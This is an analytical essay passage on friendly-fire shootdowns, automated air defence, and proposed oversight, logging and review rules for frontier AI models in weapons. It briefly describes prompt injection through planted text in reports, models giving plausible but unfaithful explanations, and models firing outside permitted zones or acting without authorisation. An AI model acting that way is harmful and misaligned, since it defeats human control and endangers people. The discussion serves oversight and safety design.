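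On 8 January 2020, the crew of an Iranian short-range air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar, which was then off by 107 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through, and the operator fired without the required approval. Airliners had continued to take off from Tehran through the night, and closing the airspace would have prevented the disaster even with a misaligned radar.

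The USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea in December 2024 after an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both aviators ejected and survived. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification system was not working, the people on watch did not know this, and the ship's data link had been failing for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had just taken over. The ship's crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship missiles. Investigators wrote that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their finding that it was not "prudent".

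The ship fired at two jets within about a minute. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Air Force Times' reconstruction of the night, the officer overseeing the battle gave no order to stop until almost five minutes after a radio call of "Stop shooting at us". The second jet survived because the missile's motor burned out and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it.

That delay is a problem for what the Navy calls "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* recommends the principle for ships that may have only seconds to fire. It lets crews act quickly, but it gives little protection if the superior doesn't know what they are shooting at.

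### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

On the morning of 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could have meant a missile battery, but Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) attributes the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former fighter pilot said that a pilot should first query the other aircraft electronically and, if it does not reply, identify it by sight. Nobody has explained publicly why that didn't happen. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before the shootdowns. Iranian pilots later claimed to have caused the confusion by flying two old F-5s into Kuwait (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots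 claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They had an obvious reason to boast, but if they were right, two cheap aircraft led to the loss of three modern US fighters.

On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile launches. Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the pilot ejected safely and that the investigation was still open two days later. The Pentagon announced it would now call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire, so anyone searching for later cases will need both terms.

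An explosion in Bahrain on 9 March is more disputed. It injured 32 people, and academic researchers concluded that an interceptor from an American-operated Patriot battery was probably involved, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bahrain Blast Linked to Likely US-Run Patriot Missile* (2026). Their analysis, Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (2026), cites the pattern of damage, the lack of drone debris and a video that shows an interceptor at the time of the flash. Bahrain says a Patriot intercepted an Iranian drone and prevented many deaths, according to Mills (2026) in *Bahrain cites Patriot interception March 9 Iranian drone incident*. Either account is possible, but neither shows that the battery was in automatic mode.

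### Which faults were the machine's

Of the cases with published findings, only the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown happened without anyone deciding to fire at that moment. In the others, a person made the decision, so requiring approval for each shot would not have saved the Tornado or either airliner.

Full automation would not have prevented most of these shootdowns either. The Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado, and any software using data from the misaligned Iranian radar would have put the airliner in the wrong place. The Vincennes is the exception, because a program that compared the airliner's recorded climb and air corridor with the profile of an attacking fighter might have held fire when the frightened crew launched its missiles.

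These cases cannot show whether people prevent more mistakes than they cause, because public inquiries rarely follow when an operator refuses to fire. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. Hawley mentions reports of several close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991.

Many of the faults began long before the attack. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that the system tended to misclassify tracks, but operators' training did not include this warning. In a briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at following other air traffic. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed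 in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

### Trusting the machine too much

According to Hawley, Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". Experiments suggest that people defer to automated advice even without such a culture.

In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, published two experiments on simulated drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their decision. The robot's advice was random, but participants reversed their decision more than half the time when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

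The participants were not soldiers, and they had some reason to accept a second opinion because they were unsure of their memory. But an operator handling the fifteenth approval of the night is also unsure and has less time to decide.

Training people to use AI may not be enough to solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received advice without planted errors.

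A base that already includes friendly aircraft in its drills without warning can have the software label some of them as hostile, to test whether operators notice the error. The Army has done part of this since 2003 by teaching Patriot trainees to question the computer's classification. A general described the operators' job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley still doubts that people can do it reliably.

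### A handover in five steps

A base can divide the handover into five steps, each with its own check. The officer in charge of the defence makes the first three choices, and the operator supervises.

| Step | Choice | Typical fault | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the warning | Is the attack real? | Interference or a misaligned radar creates a false track | A second sensor shows nothing there, or puts the object elsewhere |
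| Check the conditions | Do the attack and the equipment match what officials approved? | Identification or a data link has failed unnoticed | Aircraft known to be friendly appear as "unknown" |
| Enable the mode | Which targets, in which zone, for how long? | An order has an effect the officer did not intend | The system lists targets the officer did not expect |
| Supervise | Continue or stop? | Everyone waits for someone else to order a stop | A pilot protests by radio, or a "missile" climbs or slows |
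| Return to manual | Is another period necessary? | The mode outlasts the attack | No new hostile tracks, but friendly aircraft are returning |

The second sensor should be of a different kind from the first, or the same interference may fool both. A ship facing a low-flying hypersonic missile does not have time to check the second sensor, so its captain has to complete the first three steps when intelligence suggests an attack is likely and accept that the ship may then spend hours in automatic mode.

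For the second step, the crew can query a friendly aircraft whose position it already knows. If the aircraft doesn't answer, the crew should keep automatic fire off wherever friendly aircraft may be. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a similar exchange with every aircraft after take-off. Each new crew should repeat the check instead of relying on the last crew's report.

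At the base facing 200 drones, the officer might let the battery fire for three minutes at small, slow objects below 500 metres, except in a corridor for returning friendly aircraft. Before the mode starts, the screen should list every track the battery would fire at immediately. Such a list might have prevented the shot at the F/A-18 in 2003, because the officer would have seen that "ready" meant "fire". Reading it takes a few of the 100 seconds, but the officer does it only once.

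During the engagement, one operator's only job should be to stop it if necessary, without needing permission. A mistaken stop order delays the defence by a few seconds, but failing to give a necessary one can lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew. The operator should also hear the pilots' radio channel, since the pilots over the Red Sea knew what was happening before the officers in charge did.

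The battery should return to manual control after its three minutes of automatic control, unless the officer extends the period by repeating the second step. An alarm shortly before the end reduces the risk that the defence stops in the middle of a raid. If the officer is injured, the mode will still expire, and the base may then be unable to approve enough interceptions to stop the remaining drones. A named deputy who can extend the period is a better safeguard than a mode that never expires. The designer also has to decide what happens to interceptors already in flight. Letting them continue is reasonable if the crew has confirmed the targets, but aborting them is safer if the mode ended because someone suspected a mistake.

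### What a false warning costs

A false warning matters less when the response is an interceptor than when it is an attack on another country. Let p be the chance that the warning is real, M the harm that firing would prevent if it is, and F the harm that firing would cause if it is not. Firing makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a real drone would do 99 times as much harm as a wasted interceptor, firing is worthwhile when the chance that the drone is real exceeds 1%. In March 2018, Iron Dome mistakenly launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, an expensive but tolerable error. If an airliner might be in the way, a false alarm could do far more harm, so firing requires more confidence that the threat is real. Interceptors also run out, so an enemy can use decoys to make each false alarm more harmful.

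For a counterstrike, F could be a nuclear war, while M is small because retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight, so the required confidence is close to certainty. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

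Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But he had to judge within minutes, and he later said he had not been sure. If the same system had controlled interceptors, a mistake would have wasted five or more of them.

### Replacing the rules with a frontier model

A frontier model would make several steps of the handover harder. If it takes six seconds to answer, a drone flying at 40 metres per second moves 240 metres before the answer arrives, and a jet flying at 250 metres per second moves 1.5 km. The jet may also turn, as the Tornado was about to do. Each answer should therefore include the time its data was collected and expire if the target has since changed course. The model could still rank targets or advise holding fire, but the older software should do the aiming.

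A frontier model's errors would also be harder to anticipate. After the Tornado inquiry, engineers could in principle narrow the missile criteria and check which aircraft the new limits would exclude. Nobody can edit a frontier model's judgment in the same way, and a crew cannot learn a short list of its weak points. Fixed rules handle context poorly, though. A model given the published return routes might have detected that the supposed missile was flying like an aircraft returning to base. A cautious design would let the model object to a shot but not start one, and would send each objection to the operator. Objections can also be wrong, so the base would have to test how many real drones they would let through.

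An attacker would try to cause such objections, for example by sending drones along the friendly return route. The same trick could work against fixed rules. If a model reads reports or radio transcripts, an enemy could also plant text in them that the model treats as an instruction. The base can reduce that risk by giving the model only sensor data during an engagement, but the model then loses some of the context that made it useful.

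Jamming is a problem for both the model and its supervisor. Hepworth and colleagues list limited bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the difficulties of using robots in military conditions. The crews that shot down the Tornado and Flight 752 both had poor contact with their headquarters. Even if the base has its own copy of the model, jamming could leave a supervisor elsewhere unable to stop the weapons.

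If automatic fire continues after the supervisor's link is lost, nobody can stop a mistake, but if it stops, the enemy can switch off the defence by jamming the link. The base can avoid this choice by putting the supervisor on site with a stop button connected by cable. Where that is impossible, the battery could finish engaging tracks that a person had already confirmed and hold fire on new ones until the link returns. A second wave might then get through, so the base needs weapons that a local crew can fire by hand.

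## Reviewing the use afterwards

Once a raid is over and the battery is back under manual control, a review must settle whether the emergency was real, whether the system stayed within its limits, and whether it fired at the right objects. It must also settle whether anyone may use the system again, including the same base the next night.

A review needs different standards for the officer and the system. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway. He had honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the tribunal judged him on what he knew at the time. That standard is fair for deciding whether to punish an officer, but a system that made an understandable mistake may make it again. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules, but the battery's criteria for identifying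 missiles still needed changing.

### What the battery has to record

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Was the emergency real? | Timed data from every sensor; the decision window; who was on duty; which other weapons worked |
| Did the system stay within its limits? | Model version and settings; permitted targets, zone and period; the rules and approvals in force that night; the time and place of every shot |
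| Were the engagements right? | The model's inputs and outputs for every track, including those it left alone; operators' approvals, refusals and stop orders; identification signals, flight plans and wreckage |
| May anyone use it again? | All of these, plus late answers, near misses and a replay of the raid on the older software |

The battery has to save most of this automatically, because a crew cannot write it down in 100 seconds and what people report may differ from what the system recorded, as it did on the Vincennes.

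Automatic records are more important with a frontier model, because its answers can vary between runs and the vendor may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone investigates. The base should therefore keep a copy of the model, its settings and the exact input it received. It should also keep any explanation the model wrote, but investigators should not assume that this gives the real cause of a decision, because models can produce plausible reasons that had little to do with their answers.

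Storage is a small problem. A radar that updates 200 tracks ten times a second for 100 seconds, at 200 bytes per update, produces a 40-megabyte file. Ten video cameras recording at 10 megabits per second would add about 1.25 gigabytes in that time. Synchronising the clocks takes more care, since a jet flying at 250 metres per second will appear 250 metres out of place if the radar's clock and the model's differ by one second.

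Recording should run continuously, so that investigators can see the minutes before the crew switched to automatic. A second copy should go to storage that the base cannot alter and that would survive a hit on the base. If the recorder fails before an attack, the crew should use the tested software and leave the model off, because nobody could properly review what the model did.

### Acting first in surveillance and war

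American law already lets officials act first and seek approval later in other fields. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the wiretap immediately, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the court refuses or nobody applies, the wiretap must stop. The government then generally may not use what it collected, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves.

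In an emergency, the court decides later but applies the same standard. The Attorney General must find that the facts would justify an ordinary order. An equivalent rule for weapons would let officials finish the paperwork after an attack, but the evidence would still have to exist beforehand, so the rule would not help an officer who wanted to use an untested model.

The procedure has kept a judge involved, but its limits have loosened. Congress originally allowed 24 hours for the application, then extended the deadline to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. Attorney General John Ashcroft told senators in 2003 that he had approved more than 170 emergency requests in 2002, over three times the total for the previous 23 years. The September 11 attacks explain much of that increase, but the increase also shows how quickly officials can come to rely on an emergency power.

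It is harder to tell how strict the court has been. It rejected only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications, ordinary and emergency, between 1979 and 2012. In 2013, its presiding judge replied to critics that the court's questions had led the government to substantially change about a quarter of its applications over three months. But the court depends heavily on what the government tells it. In 2020, the Justice Department's inspector general compared 25 applications with their supporting files and found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of them. The department later judged most of the errors it examined to be immaterial.

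The War Powers Resolution of 1973 has worked less well. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war to report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw the forces within 60 days unless Congress approves. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to leave safely.

Presidents have sent Congress well over 100 reports, but have rarely accepted the 60-day deadline for withdrawal. Only Gerald Ford's 1975 report on the rescue of the ship Mayaguez cited the provision that starts the 60 days, and that operation was already over. When the bombing of Libya passed 60 days in 2011, Barack Obama's administration argued that American operations there did not amount to "hostilities". Congress voted to end American involvement in the war in Yemen in 2019 and hostilities against Iran in 2020, but Donald Trump vetoed both resolutions.

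A president can easily send a report, but the withdrawal deadline depends on a term that the president's own lawyers interpret. An air-defence exception can avoid this weakness by starting its deadlines at an event the battery records, such as the first automatic shot. It should also expire unless someone renews it, so that stopping it doesn't require a veto-proof majority.

### A timetable with consequences

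A drafter could use these deadlines, all counted from the first automatic shot in the raid:

| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do | If they miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | The next commander up | Continue, restrict or suspend use | Use stops |
| 72 hours | The unit | Send a factual report to the inspector general, the testers and other bases, with notice to Congress | Use stops |
| 90 days | Investigators from outside the command | Send findings to the command and Congress on the same day, and publish a summary | The exception lapses |
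| 180 days | The official who granted the exception | Renew it on the basis of the findings and new tests | The exception expires |

If the original waiver ends before 180 days, its end date should apply. A new raid should not restart the longer deadlines, or a base under frequent attack would never reach them.

Six hours leaves time for a decision before the next night's raid. Some events should suspend the model at once, including a hit on a friendly or civilian aircraft, a shot outside the permitted zone, or a failed stop order. The crew would then go back to the tested software.

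The 72-hour report should stick to recorded facts and leave out the cause. Early explanations are often wrong, as the Pentagon's was after the Vincennes shootdown. A version of the report can also serve as the notice to the vendor that a general defensive clause would require.

Investigators need to get the records directly from the protected store, because a command that selects the records can influence the findings. They also need witnesses to be honest. After serious accidents, the US Air Force conducts a safety investigation that can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate legal investigation whose report it can release. Holding two investigations after an emergency use would let an operator admit in confidence to approving ten shots without looking, while still giving the public an account of what happened.

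Replaying the attack on the older software can show whether the model was needed. If the model stopped 197 of 200 drones and the older software would have stopped 195, there is little reason to renew the exception. The replay is less reliable after the first few shots, because different shots would have left different drones in the air and different wreckage on the radar.

### Sharing reports between bases

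A base that investigates only its own mistakes can miss a fault it shares with others. If the fault causes one strange shot at each of five bases, each base may dismiss its own as bad luck. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also require autonomous systems to record the data and logic they use to select targets. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who calls such measures part of the "foundational infrastructure" for deploying military AI safely.

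Near misses may be the most useful entries, because they reveal faults before anyone dies. But people have to be willing to report them. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. An operator who almost fired at a friendly helicopter would need similar protection.

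Somebody also has to act on the entries. Tests of Patriot produced warnings that did little good because they never reached its operators. A named office should be required to answer each serious entry by a deadline. The repository should also explicitly cover supervised base defence, which the Coons–Reed bill exempts from its general policy.

Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill would instead require AI companies to report incidents to the Pentagon. They would have 72 hours from discovery to report the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), foreign attempts to gain access, or tampering with training data or the supply chain. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees,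 and the same deadline would apply to incidents the Pentagon discovered itself.

These provisions would cover some failures in air defence but not others. A model that fired outside its permitted zone would probably count as taking unauthorised action. A model that mistook a friendly jet for a missile might not count as an incident if the company had already disclosed that weakness. A mistake by the crew or by ordinary fire-control software would fall outside the listed kinds of incident unless the Secretary added it. The company might also not know about a shot if it cannot see how the military uses its model.

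The bill's logging rule covers more than its list of incidents to be reported to Congress. Before approving a high-consequence use of AI, an official would have to ensure that its records could support investigation and "after-action review". If the list included every unintended engagement, whatever the cause, Congress would receive reports on them based on those records.

### The Minab school strike

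On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the city of Minab. Published death tolls range from 156 to 182, and most of the dead were children. The case shows what can happen to a review when the findings are embarrassing, although it doesn't indicate how much time an air-defence crew has, because the strike was a planned attack on a fixed target.

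Analysts finished two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week, and their work indicated that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Some American personnel reportedly knew within hours that the target was a school, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

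Just Security reports that on March 13, Hegseth announced that US Central Command, which was running the war, had appointed an officer to investigate. The Pentagon said the officer came from outside the command. According to lawmakers, the officer submitted a first version of the report in April, which would have met a 90-day deadline for findings.

The report then stayed with Central Command. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said the outside investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came because failures going back years needed more study. Other sources said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes.

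Twenty-five Senate Democrats, including sponsors of all five autonomous weapons bills, wrote to Hegseth on July 13, giving him a week to provide the full investigation, a public version, a briefing and a plan to prevent another such strike (U.S. Senate, 2026). A Pentagon official answered only that the investigation was continuing, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the November 3 elections. The findings were still unpublished on November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

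Most of what the public knows therefore comes from leaks and outsiders. According to press reports summarised in the U.S. Senate letter, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database, and nobody corrected the database after later reviews of the site. Commanders also reportedly ignored warnings that the intelligence was old, for the sake of "expediency".

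A UN fact-finding mission reported in September, although the US government had not answered its requests for information. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks (AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026)). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified in May that the case was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Trump had said in June that he did not think the missile was American.

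The role of AI remains disputed. The military was using the Maven Smart System to help find targets, and press reports citing US officials blame excessive reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. O'Connor also reports that former officials think such systems largely performed as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up. Palantir, which supplies Maven's software, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault. RSN's *Pentagon* reports that in March, 120 Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it. Reviewers could answer both questions using a log of Maven's outputs and each person's approval.

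The Minab investigation supports sending findings to Congress and the command on the same day, because the delay came after the outside officer had submitted a report. It also supports protecting reviewers from the people their findings may embarrass. In 2025, Hegseth fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after its assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims of success. Cohen's sources said Pentagon leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of that episode with the Minab investigation.

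The offices that would do such reviews were already struggling. In May, The Intercept (2026) reported an inspector general's finding that, by the end of fiscal 2025, the Pentagon had not fully carried out any objective of its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm. The Intercept (2026) also reported that in August the Pentagon gave Congress its annual report on civilian casualties without releasing it to the public. A drafter who relies on later review should check that the office responsible has the staff to do it.

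### For and against reviewing later

Supporters of using a system first and reviewing it afterwards can point out that the harm from not defending is immediate. If 180 armed drones get through, people on the base may die while officials discuss test results. An attacker can also strike while the paperwork is incomplete, and officials may have delayed that paperwork for reasons unrelated to safety.

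Real attacks also provide evidence that tests cannot, such as how an enemy reacts when its first wave fails. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a human or a machine decides. He said militaries that do not assess the effects of using AI cannot tell whether it is making things better or worse.

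The threat of immediate harm is a strong argument for using the new model only if the base has no adequate alternative. If tested software and group approval are available, the new model helps only by stopping extra drones, and nobody knows how many more an untested model would stop. The argument is better for a ship alone at sea whose ordinary software has failed, since an error there would probably just waste an interceptor. Even then, there would need to be evidence beforehand that the model could do the job and that the crew could stop it.

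Lewis's argument for checking afterwards also applies to systems that passed every test before use, so it gives no particular reason to skip the tests. A review also doesn't guarantee learning if the people still fighting cannot see what investigators have learned, as reportedly happened after Minab.

Opponents' main objection is that a review cannot undo a death. A court can stop the government from using an unlawful recording, but it has no comparable remedy for passengers killed when their airliner is shot down by mistake. Compensation and punishment may matter to the families, but they come too late to protect anyone in the first accident. Only limits that apply before the shot answer this objection, such as closed airspace, a ban on automatic fire at crewed aircraft, a working stop button and enough testing to estimate the error rate.

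A good combat record can also be the result of luck. A model with a 10% chance of firing at a friendly aircraft in each raid would still get through ten independent raids without an error about 35% of the time, and its crew would probably then trust it. By the same reasoning that gives the 3/n rule for tests, ten raids without an error show only that the error rate per raid is likely to be below about 26%. Reviewers should therefore examine near misses as closely as accidents, and officials should require new test results for renewal even after a perfect record in combat.

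Reviewers may also be reluctant to criticise people who have just survived an attack. The captain of the Vincennes later received a medal for his time in command. But the Navy's investigators concluded that the Gettysburg's captain had been wrong to fire. Independence helps, but a good result can sway even an outsider. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people rated the same decision more highly when they learned that it had turned out well. Investigators could counter this by giving some reviewers the records only up to the moment of firing, mixed with records from drills, and asking whether they would have fired.

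Permission to test later also gives developers and commanders less reason to test now. If a base can use an untested model in an emergency, its managers may spend the testing budget on something else. An exception can remove the incentive to delay by covering only model versions that have already passed a minimum set of tests, and by ending if the developer misses the deadline for the remaining tests.
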